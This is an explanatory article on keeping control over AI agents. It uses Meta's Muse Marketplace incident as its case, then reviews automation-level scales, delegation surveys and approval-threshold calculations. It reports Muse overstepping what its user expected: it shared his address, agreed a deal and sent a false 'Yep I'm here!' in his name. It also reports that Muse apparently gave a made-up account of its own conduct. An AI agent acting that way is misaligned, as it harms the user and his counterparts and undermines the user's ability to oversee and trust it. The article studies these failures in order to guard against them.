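# Keeping control over what an AI agent does for you: rules, consent, and limits on automated posting and redaction

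## What handing an action to an AI involves

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It can send an email reply that a chatbot could only draft, and it can also publish posts, black out names in documents, buy goods and delete files. Agents often act from the accounts of the person they work for, the user. The user's counterparts are the people at the other end, such as a buyer, a colleague or a reader, and what reaches them carries the user's name. Delegating means giving an agent an action or a goal, with some authority to decide how to carry it out.

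Engineers have studied delegation to machines for decades, and much of their vocabulary comes from remote-controlled submarines and aircraft cockpits. People have only recently begun delegating private errands this way. According to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, X put its Grok Bot into beta in August 2026, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September, and OpenAI brought out a line of "always on" helpers called dots soon afterwards. People downloaded Muse 3 million times in its first week, according to a press figure repeated in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026).

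### The Muse case

*Introducing Muse*, Meta's announcement of 8 September 2026, described Muse as a secure, private agent that helps people meet their goals on its own initiative. Later that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse spend a day handling his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a computer keyboard.

Meta's Muse agreed a low price with a Marketplace buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb did not find out until late that night. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, took the timeline from a message that Muse sent to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and wrote several times. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse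 then apologized to the buyer, again from Robb's account, and offered to try another day.

Robb had permitted more of this than he realised. He had entered the address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse send replies without his approval each time. When he later reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). He had assumed that Muse would ask him before accepting an offer or sharing the address, whatever he had clicked at the start.

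It is less certain whether Muse followed Robb's instructions afterwards. He told it never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. He says he also told it to stop sharing his address, tested the instruction with friends, and saw the address go out again. That detail comes from *Muse Said He Was Home*, on the small commentary site Chatbots Behaving Badly, and deserves less weight than the messages from the night itself, which The Guardian reviewed. A separate error is better established. Muse apparently suggested to a buyer for another item that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum, and Meta acknowledged the error when Grantham-Philips asked about it.

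Meta's position on the keyboard sale changed over the following weeks. David Singleton of the Muse team first wrote on X that in every similar report, the company had found that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. Robb disputed this, saying Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. After Meta's review, Singleton reported on its behalf "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta also intends to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer.

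Singleton and Robb can both be right. Meta had attached the permission to a channel, Marketplace messages, and every step Muse took went through it. Robb was thinking in terms of acts, and he saw answering "is it still available?" as different from accepting an offer or inviting a stranger to his building. No control technically failed, because there was none at the point where he expected one.

### Access, authorisation, voice and the power to stop

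This case was a privacy failure, but "privacy" covers several questions that a designer or user has to settle separately.

Access is what the agent can reach. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech, whom Grantham-Philips interviewed, compares using an agent to giving someone your keys along with a to-do list. The agent can usually reach more than its tasks require. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history in under a second, and that a user who later withdraws access cannot take back what the agent has already seen. An inbox consists largely of what friends and relatives have written, so giving an agent access to it also exposes the messages of people who never agreed to this.

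Authorisation is what the user has permitted the agent to do with the things it can access. Muse needed the address to arrange a pickup, so its access was reasonable. The problem was when and to whom it could disclose the address, and whether it could also agree a price and a time. Arntz warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or to commit the user to a meeting. A friend handling the sale would also have had the address, but would have called Robb before sending anyone round.

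Handing an action to an AI can also mean letting it speak in the user's name. The messages came from Robb's account in the first person, so the buyer had no reason to suspect software. "Yep I'm here!" disclosed nothing confidential, but it was false, and the buyer, who had brought his wife and daughter, stood outside for another eleven minutes. A user may be content for an agent to pass on facts about a keyboard but not want it to say where he is. When such a statement is wrong, the user gets the bad rating, and the apology is made in his name, though in this case Robb had not written that either. Whether such messages also bind the user legally is a separate question.

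To stop an agent, a user must first know that it is doing something. Robb didn't know until the buyer was at the building. Putting the phone away would not have helped, because Muse runs on its own cloud computer, and EconoTimes notes that Meta says closing the app does not stop it. Robb eventually disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which cut off its future access to them, but the buyer still had the address.

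These four can vary independently. An agent that can read every message but send none has wide access but cannot speak for its user. A scheduling agent may speak for its user all day with access only to a calendar. Someone who asks only what data an agent sees will miss the part of the Muse case that put a family outside a stranger's building.

### How an agent gets from an instruction to an action

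A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds tools, which are small, single-purpose pieces of software for tasks such as fetching new messages, searching a calendar or sending a reply. The model receives a description of the tools along with the user's instructions. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model may then make another request. This cycle, called the loop, continues until the model produces a final answer or something external stops it. The tools act through connected accounts, so a tool for sending replies does nothing until the user has linked an account to send them from.

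For a Marketplace sale, the steps might run as follows.

1. A buyer's message arrives and starts the loop.
2. The software passes the message to the model, together with the listing, the user's instructions and the available tools.
3. The model produces a request to send a reply that accepts the buyer's price.
4. The software looks up whether Marketplace replies need the user's approval, finds "always allow", and sends the reply.
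5. The buyer asks where to come, and the loop starts again.

No step in that sequence requires a person. The permission check in step 4 runs, but it covers only the kind of tool being used, not what the reply commits the user to. Meta describes separate checks in Muse for sending email and for making purchases. Accepting an offer to sell is about as consequential as buying something, but on Marketplace the acceptance is sent as an ordinary message.

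Limits on an agent can be given to the model as instructions or built into the surrounding software, and how well a limit holds depends a good deal on which. The model receives an instruction such as "don't share my address" or "nothing below my minimum" as text. It usually follows the instruction but sometimes doesn't, and may lose track of it among everything else it has to process. A limit in the software works regardless of what the model outputs. In Muse, according to Techlicious, a second system called Sentinel reviews every internet request before it goes out, and the agent can log in to sites or pay for things without seeing the passwords and card details. Software limits are firm but narrow. A filter can reliably block a forbidden website, but recognising that a polite two-line reply gives away a seller's bargaining position is much harder.

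A dispute over another Muse user illustrates the firm kind of limit. Jason Aten, an Inc. magazine columnist, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from the Messages app, though he hadn't given it that access. Meta answered that this would require the user to switch on both a macOS permission called Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) tested part of this claim. Reece added code to his own Mac app that tried to read the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. When he tried to go through Terminal, another program that might already have the permission, macOS showed a prompt asking him to confirm. The test shows a barrier outside the agent that no output from the model can remove, but it doesn't settle what happened on Aten's Mac, and Reece doesn't claim that it does.

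Reece also concluded that Muse had made up its first explanation of how it came to read the notifications. An agent's account of its own conduct can be wrong in the same ways as any other model output, so a log kept by the surrounding software is better evidence. The minute-by-minute timeline in Robb's case came from Muse and warrants some caution for this reason, although The Guardian's reading of the messages gave a similar wait of about 20 minutes.

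The user can step in at three points. Before the agent starts, the user chooses which accounts to connect and what to put in the instructions. The user can also set standing rules, which are advance decisions to allow a whole kind of action, require the agent to ask first, or forbid it. "Allow Always" is a standing rule. While the agent runs, it can ask the user to allow or refuse one particular action, which is called an approval request. A user who is watching can also interrupt. After the action, the user can read the log, send a correction, or reverse what is reversible. An override is any way to stop or correct an agent, or reverse its actions, once it has started.

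A user who intervenes later knows more about what the agent is actually doing, but may have less left to change. Robb made his only decision at set-up, before there was a buyer, a price or an evening. By the time he had the facts, only the apology was left, and Muse had already sent it.

### From levels of automation to user roles

The standard way to describe how much of a task is left to a machine in engineering is a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed the best-known one at MIT in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Signals to an underwater vehicle travel slowly, so an operator on the surface cannot steer every movement and must leave some of the work to an onboard computer. Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways of dividing the work between human and computer. At level 1, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer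 to carry out. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it tells the human in time to prevent the action, and at level 7, it acts and then reports. At level 8, it reports only if asked, at level 9, only if it decides to, and at level 10, it also decides whether to do the job at all.

The scale still fits modern products well. An approval request is level 5. A setting like "Allow Always" moves the agent to level 7 or higher. The exact level depends on what the agent reports and when, which users can easily overlook if the set-up screen mentions only permission.

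Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) refined the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. An air traffic system might gather and sort radar data with no human help but leave the choice of a new course to the controller. They proposed choosing the levels by looking first at the effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then at the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. Where mistakes would have serious consequences, they advised automating decisions only to a moderate level, even if the machine gathers information very well.

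In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated at two conferences whether people should delegate everyday computer work to software agents. They published the exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people act on visible objects, see the result at once and can undo it, as when they drag a file to a folder. He argued that people want to predict what a program will do and feel responsible for the outcome, and that agents put both at risk. Maes replied that the digital world had become too large and changeable, and its users too untrained, for anyone to handle every object by hand. She argued that some work would have to go to software that knows a person's habits and acts without waiting for a command. She did not want agents to replace good interfaces,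 and she accepted that users must be able to understand and control an agent.

The products of 2026 have taken the approach Maes favored, for the reason she gave, but Shneiderman's test still applies. Robb could not have predicted from the setting he chose that a buyer would be outside his building that evening, so the design fell short of both Maes's conditions and Shneiderman's test.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang updated the scale for language-model agents. They define each of five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Suppose a colleague emails to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to Friday and whether she can have the draft budget.

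| Role of the user | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Looks up Friday's calendar or shortens a paragraph on request | Writes the reply and sends it |
| Collaborator | Drafts parts of the reply and finds the budget file | Works on the same draft, and takes over or hands back at any point |
| Consultant | Runs the task, and stops to ask whether Friday suits and whether the colleague should see the budget | Answers the questions, which shape the reply |
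| Approver | Settles on Friday and writes the reply, then pauses before attaching a financial document | Allows or refuses that one step |
| Observer | Moves the meeting, attaches the budget and sends the reply | Can read the log afterwards or switch the agent off |

Products most easily blur the line between consultant and approver. A consultant supplies something the agent lacks, such as the fact that Friday is a child's birthday, while an approver can only accept or reject a finished proposal. If the agent asks only for approval, the birthday may never come up.

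Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A developer can put a very strong model behind an interface that leaves the user as operator, or let a weak one run unattended, so better models don't have to come with less supervision.

### Why one level is too coarse

Even the small email above involves several decisions: whether to reply, what to say about Friday, whether the budget can be shared outside the organization, whom to copy in, and when to send. A sensible user might be an observer for the calendar search, a consultant on the date and an approver for the attachment, so calling the whole product an "approver-level agent" would give that user little information. The four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues only partly solve this, because choosing a date and releasing a document both count as decisions in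 their model but need different treatment.

Robb's expectations were mixed in this way. He was happy to be an observer while Muse answered questions about the keyboard, but he thought he was an approver for offers and visits. The setting made him an observer for everything. A lower level for every message wouldn't have suited him either, since an agent that asks before every "yes, still available" saves a seller very little work. He needed different levels for different messages in the same conversation, and sorting them means looking at what each message does. "Yes" in answer to "do you still have it?" and "yes" in answer to "can I come tonight?" go through the same tool to the same person, but only the second agrees to a visit.

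A level of automation also doesn't show how much a system can access or affect. An unsupervised spam filter ranks near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it can do little worse than hide a legitimate email. An agent that asks before acting ranks in the middle, but if it has access to a bank account and ten years of correspondence, one careless approval can do far more damage. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the US Defense Science Board (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop arguing over definitions of levels, partly because they drew attention to the computer and away from how computer and operator work together.

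The role-based scale is better in that respect because it starts from the person, but a user can be in a role without knowing it. An approver who waits to be asked has no reason to keep checking the log, so an observer who thinks he is an approver, as Robb did all evening, neither approves actions nor watches the log.

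## Deciding which actions to hand over

If asked, Robb would have split the work of selling the keyboard between Muse and himself. Products rarely offer users that choice. Researchers have asked a few thousand people to make similar choices, and their answers depended heavily on the task.

### What people say they would delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Between April and July 2026, each respondent saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which produced 2,601 evaluations. For each scenario, respondents rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

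| Area of life | Mean desired automation (0 to 4) | Examples of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels, following up a lost bag |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, translating, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language, making flashcards |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, adjusting the heating |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Tracking a budget, cancelling subscriptions |
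| Workplace | 1.96 | Preparing expense claims, reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Interpreting symptoms, tracking medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories, editing video |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Journaling, finding ways to cope with stress |

Most areas average close to 2, which means "a moderate amount", but answers within an area differed considerably. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were for handing over the entire task and 18.7% for handing over none of it. Communication had the largest share for full automation, at 25.3%. In mental health, that share was 10.0%, and 31.8% wanted no automation.

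The communication figure may not apply to agents that post or reply. It is based on five scenarios: drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. None involved publishing, and someone who asks for a draft hasn't agreed to have it sent.

People can also want a task automated without valuing it highly. Travel was the category respondents most wanted to automate, yet the median respondent would pay only $5 for a travel task as a one-off service, compared with $15 for a workplace task.

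### Who wants more automation, and when

Wheeler and colleagues then examined which factors were associated with wanting more automation. Their regression model accounted for each person answering nine times and adjusted for the area of life, the scenario and the respondent's background. Trust in the agent had by far the strongest association. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with about 0.47 more points of desired automation. Wanting the AI to take the lead in a human-AI team went with 0.20 more per point, having already used AI for the task with 0.16 more, and expecting to save money with 0.07 more per point. Fear that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with 0.08 less per point.

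These are associations between answers people gave in one sitting. Someone who already wants to stop doing a chore may rate the agent as more trustworthy for that reason. Wanting an AI to lead is nearly the same as wanting it to do the work, so it explains little. The link with earlier use could mean that people become more willing to delegate after trying it, or that people who were already willing tried it first.

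Privacy concern had almost no association with desired automation (0.003) after controlling for trust and the other factors, even though it varied between areas, from 2.34 out of 5 for learning to 3.32 for both mental health and personal finance.

Privacy may still matter to people. A person who worries about what an agent will do with her data may trust it less, and her reluctance to delegate would then appear in the model as an effect of trust. The model also averages across all nine areas, so it could miss an effect that exists for bank accounts but not for recipes. A designer can't assume that a user who is eager to delegate has no objection to the data exposure that comes with it.

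### How many people ask for a veto

Respondents who wanted any automation also described, in their own words, how the AI should do the task. One researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers into eight overlapping categories, discussing unclear cases with colleagues. In two-thirds of the answers (66.2%), respondents asked for help, suggestions or collaboration. In 48.0% they asked the AI to do the task itself, and in 25.6% they asked for both. Respondents explicitly reserved review, approval or a final say for themselves in only 8.8% of answers (about 190).

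Wheeler and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a human keeps authority over important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

On its own, 8.8% is weak support for that conclusion, partly because many of the scenarios end in a recommendation, such as a restaurant or a film, which leaves nothing to veto. Appointment scheduling does commit the user to something, and there 76.8% of answers asked the AI to act on its own. But the question was about how the AI should perform the task, and respondents didn't have to say whether it should check with them first. Someone who asks for "help" with a budget probably assumes that she will still decide what to spend, and so doesn't mention it. Respondents also trusted a human-AI team more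 than an AI alone (3.43 against 3.02 out of 5), although the human in that team need not be the user.

The survey suggests that people want to share the work. They plausibly want a veto too, but Wheeler and colleagues didn't measure that directly, and the 8.8% is best read as the share who think of it unprompted. Most users won't volunteer that they want to be consulted, so an agent that treats silence as permission will misjudge what some of them want. Robb, for example, told Muse to check with him about pickups only after a buyer had been to his building.

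### When the agent really sends the email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied what happens when an agent completes the last step of a task itself. They gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five errands to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can send email, write files and run commands. The errands were finding a tuition deadline in a folder, emailing a professor, comparing three internship offers, planning a two-day schedule and checking which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each errand, the students rated the agent on several five-point scales.

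Students trusted the agent less with the email than with the other errands (3.10, against 3.80 to 3.95) and more strongly wanted it to ask before acting (4.65, against 2.40 to 2.85). All 20 mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the message without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user objects to the agent going further than she would have authorised, even if it did the job well.

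The word "unauthorised" needs care here, because the errand was to draft *and send* the email. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought there should be a guardrail before final actions, in case they wanted to add or remove something. The students had delegated the errand without meaning to give up a final check. Their complaints were mainly about the missing preview, though the quality of the writing may also have played a part, since the email had the lowest success rating of the five, at 3.70.

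A milder version of this problem occurred with the schedule. OpenClaw saved a file to the student's folder without mentioning it, and 8 of the 20 participants were surprised to find it there. The file did no harm, but they objected to not being told about it.

High stakes alone don't explain the reaction to the email. Pochampally and colleagues designed the assignment check as the highest-stakes errand, yet students demanded approval for it least. OpenClaw only identified the right file, and the student would still have had to submit it. The researchers suggest that people pull back when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. The email was both, so the study can't separate the two effects. All the students also did the errands in the same order and used the same agent, which sends without a preview. The email went to a test account, and a message to a real professor would probably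 have bothered them more.

Communication ranks near the top in one study and email at the bottom in the other, perhaps because Wheeler and colleagues offered people a draft, while OpenClaw sent the message.

### Beyond American students and AI users

Many people want an AI agent to ask before it acts, at least when the survey question mentions high stakes. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the Collective Intelligence Project's summary of a global survey on agents, reports that around eight in ten respondents preferred a system that asks permission before handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics, even if it works more slowly. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Respondents also wanted to be able to recover from mistakes, with three-quarters considering automatic refunds for an AI's financial mistakes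 very important.

The Collective Intelligence Project describes its sample of about 1,000 people as stratified and representative. Hadfield (2026), writing from within the same organisation in *The Global Representativeness Index*, is more cautious. The project recruits online and selects participants to get a mix of countries, so the sample isn't random. Hadfield counts 1,037 people in this round and calculates that, after weighting by country, gender and age to match the world's population, the results are about as precise as those from 202 randomly chosen people. Rural people are badly under-represented. With 202 people, a figure of 80% could be off by five or six points through chance alone. That error is too small to overturn the majority, but the bias from surveying only people online could still affect it. The project's regional comparisons, such as Asian respondents' greater trust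 in AI companies, rest on far fewer people and deserve less weight.

Which actions people will hand over also depends on the agent's safeguards. In November 2025, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts and discussed agents in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but became more open to those uses if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Meta and other companies that build agents were partners in the forum, and outside academics and non-profits vetted the briefing materials.

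Some people already delegate more than these answers suggest. The Collective Intelligence Project found that almost no one handed financial tasks to AI. In a later global survey by the consultancy EY (2026), 16% of respondents had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months, and 10% had used an agent to buy products. The two surveys differ in their questions and samples, so they don't establish a trend.

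### Enjoyment, competence and work

At work, people's wishes vary just as much from task to task. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers between January and May 2025, asking nearly the same question as Wheeler and colleagues. The survey covered 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs, after thinking about job security and how much they enjoyed the work. For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above the midpoint of the scale. The most common reason for wanting to hand over a task was to free up time for more valuable work.

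Workers were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint. One person in that sector wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but specified "No content creation". The correlation agrees with the effect of lost fulfilment in Wheeler and colleagues' model. Both effects are modest on average, as one would expect if enjoyment decides the choice for a few tasks and hardly matters for the rest.

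Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI specialists rate how well agents could do each task. Those ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with what workers wanted agents to do. Today's agents can do far more than the early 2025 agents the specialists were judging, but the weak correlation is still a reason not to assume that people want to hand over a task just because agents have become able to do it.

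For 47.5% of the tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the specialists thought necessary. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a preference for human agency. But workers were answering how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively, so some may have doubted the AI's competence rather than wanted a role for themselves. Better models would reassure workers who doubt the AI but make no difference to those who like the job.

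### What hypothetical answers can't tell a designer

Most of these people were imagining an agent rather than using one, and presumably they imagined one that works. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents also knew AI unusually well. About 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and more than half used a language model at least daily. People with less experience might hand over less, since earlier use was linked to wanting more automation. Scenarios averaged fewer than 60 evaluations each, so the result for any single task, such as appointment scheduling, is rough.

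People are not especially good at putting their preferences into words. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI matched participants' preferences better when it worked from choices they had made than from instructions they had written. Many participants didn't realise which version matched them better and delegated to the less accurate one.

Preferences also change after something goes wrong. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten people who had built their own AI companions and found that these builders typically added enforced limits after a breakdown. Even a person who wants an agent to ask first may approve its requests without reading them.

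A user's first list of tasks to delegate is a guess, but it will be a better guess if it starts from errands the user has already run.

### A procedure for sorting tasks

Before handing over an action, it is worth checking whether the user can undo it, who else will see it, what sensitive information it involves, and whether it matters that the user does it personally. The first two checks come from the student study, and the last comes from the findings on enjoyment and fulfilment. The survey found that sensitivity is a weak guide to what users want, but it is included because an agent can expose friends and relatives who had no part in the user's decision. The method below for combining the answers is a proposal and still needs testing.

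1. Take a recent, real example of the task and write down each separate act in it. "Sell the keyboard" becomes answering questions, agreeing a price, giving out the address and fixing a time.
2. Keep any act that would lose its point if an agent did it, whether for the user or for the person at the other end.
3. For each remaining act, work out how the user could undo it and until when. If a small change would make it reversible, make that change first.
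4. Ask who will see the result and whether it will carry the user's name. If an act is both hard to undo and visible to others, let the agent prepare it and keep the final step. If only one of these is true, hand it over with a limit, such as a range of dates.
5. List what the agent must read or reveal. Withhold anything it doesn't need, and treat the release of a sensitive detail as irreversible, since the recipient can't unlearn it.
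6. Hand over the rest.

| Task | Can the user undo it? | Who sees it? | Sensitive information | Personal meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing duplicate photos | Yes, while they are in the trash | Nobody | Family pictures | Low | Hand over, but the user empties the trash |
| Booking a dental check-up | Usually, up to a day or so before | The clinic | A few health details | None | Hand over, within dates the user gives |
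| Selling a keyboard | Not once the buyer has the address | The buyer | Home address | None | Hand over questions about the item; keep the price, address and time |
| Redacting a bank statement for a landlord | Only until it goes out | The landlord | Account numbers, spending | None | The agent marks up a copy; the user checks and sends it |
| Announcing a new job online | Partly; others may have copied it | Anyone | Possibly the employer's plans | Varies | The agent drafts; the user edits and posts |
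| Writing condolences to a friend | No | The friend | The friend's loss | High | Keep |

The third step matters most for the photos. Permanent deletion can't be undone, but moving files to the trash can, so using the trash instead makes a risky task safe. Someone else will see the dental appointment, but a phone call can fix a wrong booking. To make the booking, the agent needs the user's free dates but not her medical history.

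Selling the keyboard and redacting the bank statement should each be divided between the user and the agent. In the sale, the agent's part ends where Robb had assumed it would, before any offer or visit. The agent can find account numbers in the bank statement faster than most people can, but once the landlord opens the file, any number it missed can't be hidden again. The user should therefore check the exact copy that will be sent.

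The job announcement is the least clear-cut of the six. A consultant who posts every day may see it as routine, while someone leaving a job after twenty years may want to write it herself, and people who publish text that an AI wrote for them often feel less ownership of it. Either way, former colleagues will read the announcement before the user can take it down, so she should be the one to post it. The second step already rules out handing over the condolence letter, so the remaining steps aren't needed. An agent could still remind the user to write or look up the friend's address, because neither detracts from the letter.

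A user should repeat the exercise after the agent has done each task a few times, using the log instead of the imagined example. If she has changed none of the last ten dental or restaurant bookings, she can let the agent book within a wider range of dates. If she rewrote every draft announcement, she may as well write the next one herself.

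## Choosing when the agent must ask first

Even after sorting tasks this way, a user will hand over some that the agent sometimes gets wrong. For each of these, a designer has to decide whether the agent should go ahead or ask the user for approval first. Asking every time wastes her attention, but if the agent never asks, she has to find its mistakes afterwards. The standard way to choose is to weigh the demand on her attention against the harm that asking is likely to prevent.

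### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Two years after Shneiderman and Maes published their debate, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining their approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The paper described LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want her calendar. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted that, or did nothing.

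The choice depended on expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose opening the calendar saves the user 15 seconds if she wants it and wastes 5 seconds of her time if she doesn't. If w is the probability that she wants it, acting beats doing nothing when 15w is greater than 5(1 − w), that is, when w is above 25%.

Suppose LookOut can also ask, and that answering takes her 2 seconds. Asking is better than doing nothing when 15w is greater than 2, which means w is above about 13%. Acting is better than asking when 5(1 − w) is less than 2, which means w is above 60%. LookOut should therefore do nothing when w is below about 13%, ask when it is between 13% and 60%, and act when it is above 60%.

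These thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted window wastes 20 seconds of her time, LookOut should act only above 90% probability. If she is in a hurry and loses more by opening the calendar herself, LookOut should start asking at a lower probability. Horvitz let users change the values or set the two thresholds directly. He also recommended doing less when unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An email agent can similarly leave a draft.

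LookOut filled in an appointment but left the user to save it, so a wrong guess wasted only a few seconds of her time. Today's agents can finish the job themselves, and the harm from a mistake varies far more from one action to the next.

### A rule for a single question

Once a user has given an agent a task, the choice is usually between acting and asking. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the proposed action is unwanted (1 − w in the LookOut example).
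- d is the chance that the user, if asked, notices that it is unwanted and refuses.
- L is the loss if the unwanted action goes ahead.
- c is the cost of interrupting the user.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c every time, and the unwanted action still gets past her with probability 1 − d, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is cheaper when

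**p × d × L > c**

For example, an agent might file documents for a user who needs 30 minutes to sort out a misfiled batch and 10 seconds to answer a question. If 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong and she always notices, each question saves her 36 seconds on average, so it is worth the 10 seconds it takes. The table shows results for other numbers and adds a public post, which the next part of this section discusses.

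| Situation | p | d | L | Average saving per question | Worth 10 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing, attentive user | 2% | 1 | 30 minutes | 36 seconds | Yes |
| Filing, more reliable agent | 0.2% | 1 | 30 minutes | 3.6 seconds | No |
| Filing, inattentive user | 2% | 0.14 | 30 minutes | 5 seconds | No |
| Public post, attentive user | 0.2% | 1 | 100 hours | 12 minutes | Yes |
| Public post, inattentive user | 0.2% | 0.14 | 100 hours | 101 seconds | Yes |

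The value of 0.14 is realistic for routine prompts. The AI company Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

A designer can estimate part of this from the agent's log. If users refuse only actions they don't want, the share of requests they refuse is p × d. If a user refuses 3 requests in 100, a 10-second question is worth asking whenever an unwanted action would lose her more than about five and a half minutes. A low refusal rate may mean that the agent is rarely wrong, and then the designer can drop the question. But it may also mean that the user has stopped reading the questions, and then the designer needs another way to protect her.

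The rule also assumes that a refusal avoids the whole loss and that the user never refuses a good action by mistake. It gives no value to being consulted, although the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted to preview an email whether or not it needed changing. And it treats each question separately, though each one may lower d for those that follow.

People also give wrong or useless answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) accounts for this in a calculation for a robot that must diagnose its own failure, such as a weak grip, before choosing a repair. The human's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. A robot that diagnoses correctly 40% of the time has an expected penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even point is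 59%. Doubling the penalty for a question lowers that to 24%, and if the penalty is high enough, the robot should never ask. The decision depends on this robot's accuracy, even if a better diagnostic system exists elsewhere. A designer should likewise take p from the agent the user actually has.

### When the mistake can't be undone

Suppose an agent is about to announce a user's new job, and there is a 0.2% chance that she hasn't told her current employer yet. An error rate that low made asking pointless for the filing agent. But if announcing too early would cost her a bonus worth 100 hours of work, a 10-second question saves an attentive user 12 minutes on average. Deleting the post may not help, because her employer may already have read it.

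With an inattentive user, the question still passes the test, because 101 seconds is more than 10, but it doesn't protect her very well. More than 10 of the 12 minutes of expected loss remain after she responds carelessly to the prompt. A designer who only makes the agent ask before posting therefore leaves most of the risk in place.

Changing the other quantities can reduce it. A clearer request may raise d. An automated reviewer, a second model that checks proposed actions, can lower p before the user sees anything. The one Anthropic tested blocked 89% of the same planted commands. The designer can lower L by holding the post privately for an hour, if the user is likely to look at it in that time. Or the agent can prepare the post and leave the user to publish it, which is a more deliberate act than clicking "allow". If none of these is good enough, the agent shouldn't have the task.

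Many designers use a simpler rule based on reversibility. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including sending emails and making purchases, and generally none for reversible ones such as searching the web. This rule may require few questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of almost a million sampled actions by agents built on its models appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where an agent makes many small edits that it can reverse. The share would be much higher for an agent that answers messages all day, and most of those messages would be as harmless as "yes, still available". Reversibility is a good guide to which actions deserve a closer look, but L still has to separate harmless replies from ones that give out an address.

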